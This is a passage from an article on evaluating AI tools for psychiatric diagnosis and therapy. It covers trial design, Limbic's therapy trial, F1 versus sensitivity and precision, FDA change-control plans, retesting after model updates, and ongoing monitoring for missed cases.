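Interviewing a random fifth of the people whom the tool cleared costs less than interviewing everyone, but it may not reveal the problem. Each of the five missed people has a four-in-five chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

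0.8⁵ = 0.33

One study in three would therefore find no missed cases, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the tool catches everyone. Studies of rare disorders and suicide risk need either a much larger sample or a structured interview with every participant.

### Clinicians with and without the tool

An accurate tool can still make clinicians less accurate if they follow its mistakes. The next study should therefore randomize clinicians or clinics to work with or without the tool, and compare their diagnoses with the independent interviews. The researchers should report results separately for cases the tool got wrong, and count the questions clinicians skipped.

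A third group of clinicians should use a single model with the same evidence and a similar screen. If they do as well as the group using the multi-agent system, the hospital can choose the simpler product.

Limbic's trial shows that such a comparison is practical, although it tested therapy rather than diagnosis. According to Innolitics, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, a plain language model, or the same model with Limbic's additional programs, which detect risk, choose a therapeutic technique and check each reply before the patient hears it. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. The model averaged 4.5 with the additional programs and 3.2 without them, and the full system also outscored the human therapists.

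The trial is good evidence that components built around a model can improve a conversation. But the volunteers reported no risk of harming themselves, each had only one session, and the ratings don't show whether anyone got better. The trial also tested the components together, so it can't show which ones helped.

Those components had less impressive results when tested individually. The program that detects suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others had an F1 of 0.69. Its sensitivity and precision could both be 69%, in which case it would miss about three in ten dangerous messages. The same F1 could also come from a sensitivity of 95% and a precision of 54%, which would be much safer despite more false alarms. Developers should report both sensitivity and precision for any agent that handles emergencies.

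DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first small studies of an AI tool in live care, and CONSORT-AI is for randomized trials. Using both would help readers see how clinicians used the tool, which errors occurred and whether the software changed during the study.

### Do patients do better?

A more accurate diagnosis matters only if it leads to better care. A trial of a tool for recognizing bipolar disorder could measure how long people wait for the right treatment, how many develop mania after taking an antidepressant, and how well they function a year later. The FDA's committee asked for some similar measures for a hypothetical therapy device, including daily functioning and missed safety events. It also wanted studies to exclude few patients.

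Existing records can't replace such a trial. Correll describes work with the Mayo Clinic on 40,000 patients, in which patients had better outcomes if their clinicians had made the choices that his company's system now suggests. That is encouraging, but those patients may have been easier to treat. Clinicians often depart from standard treatment because it has already failed, and patients in that position may do worse whatever they are prescribed. Randomly giving some clinics access to the system would show whether its advice improves outcomes.

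### After a model changes

Even a successful trial tests only one version of a system. Model providers release new versions and retire old ones, and developers revise the agents' instructions and reference material. If the agents run on models from three companies, a change by any of those companies can affect the system. An update to one agent can also affect the others. For example, if a new model writes shorter interview summaries, the diagnosing agent may no longer receive evidence it used to get.

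Under FDA rules, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes it wants to make without a new application. For a multi-agent system, the plan could state which models may change, which tests the whole system must pass, and when the manufacturer must return to the previous version. The August 2026 discussion paper also suggests that model developers could file technical information with the agency for device manufacturers to refer to. Filing this information would not mean the model was approved for medical use, and the device manufacturer would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

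Developers can prepare by testing several backbone models from the start. Limbic tested four, which varied in quality on their own, but their scores converged once it added its other programs. Developers can't assume the same for diagnosis, because in Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, the full system's accuracy on the same simulated patients differed by up to 11 percentage points between backbone models.

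After an update, the developer can rerun the diagnosing and checking agents on stored transcripts and ask clinicians to review every changed diagnosis. Interviewing agents must be tested in new conversations, because a new model may ask different questions. Detecting rare but dangerous errors also requires large tests. If an updated system recognizes all 30 suicidal patients in a test, it could still miss nearly 10% of such patients in practice. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% would require testing it on about 300 suicidal patients, with none missed.

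Monitoring must continue even when the software stays the same, because the patients may change. Limbic used a language model to grade 19,674 real conversations, and experts also scored 128 of the transcripts. Automatic grading can reveal a sudden change in tone or safety, but it is poor at detecting missed questions. A clinic could check for these by giving a random sample of patients an independent structured interview every month, including some the tool had cleared. It should also decide in advance how many missed cases would make it stop using the tool.
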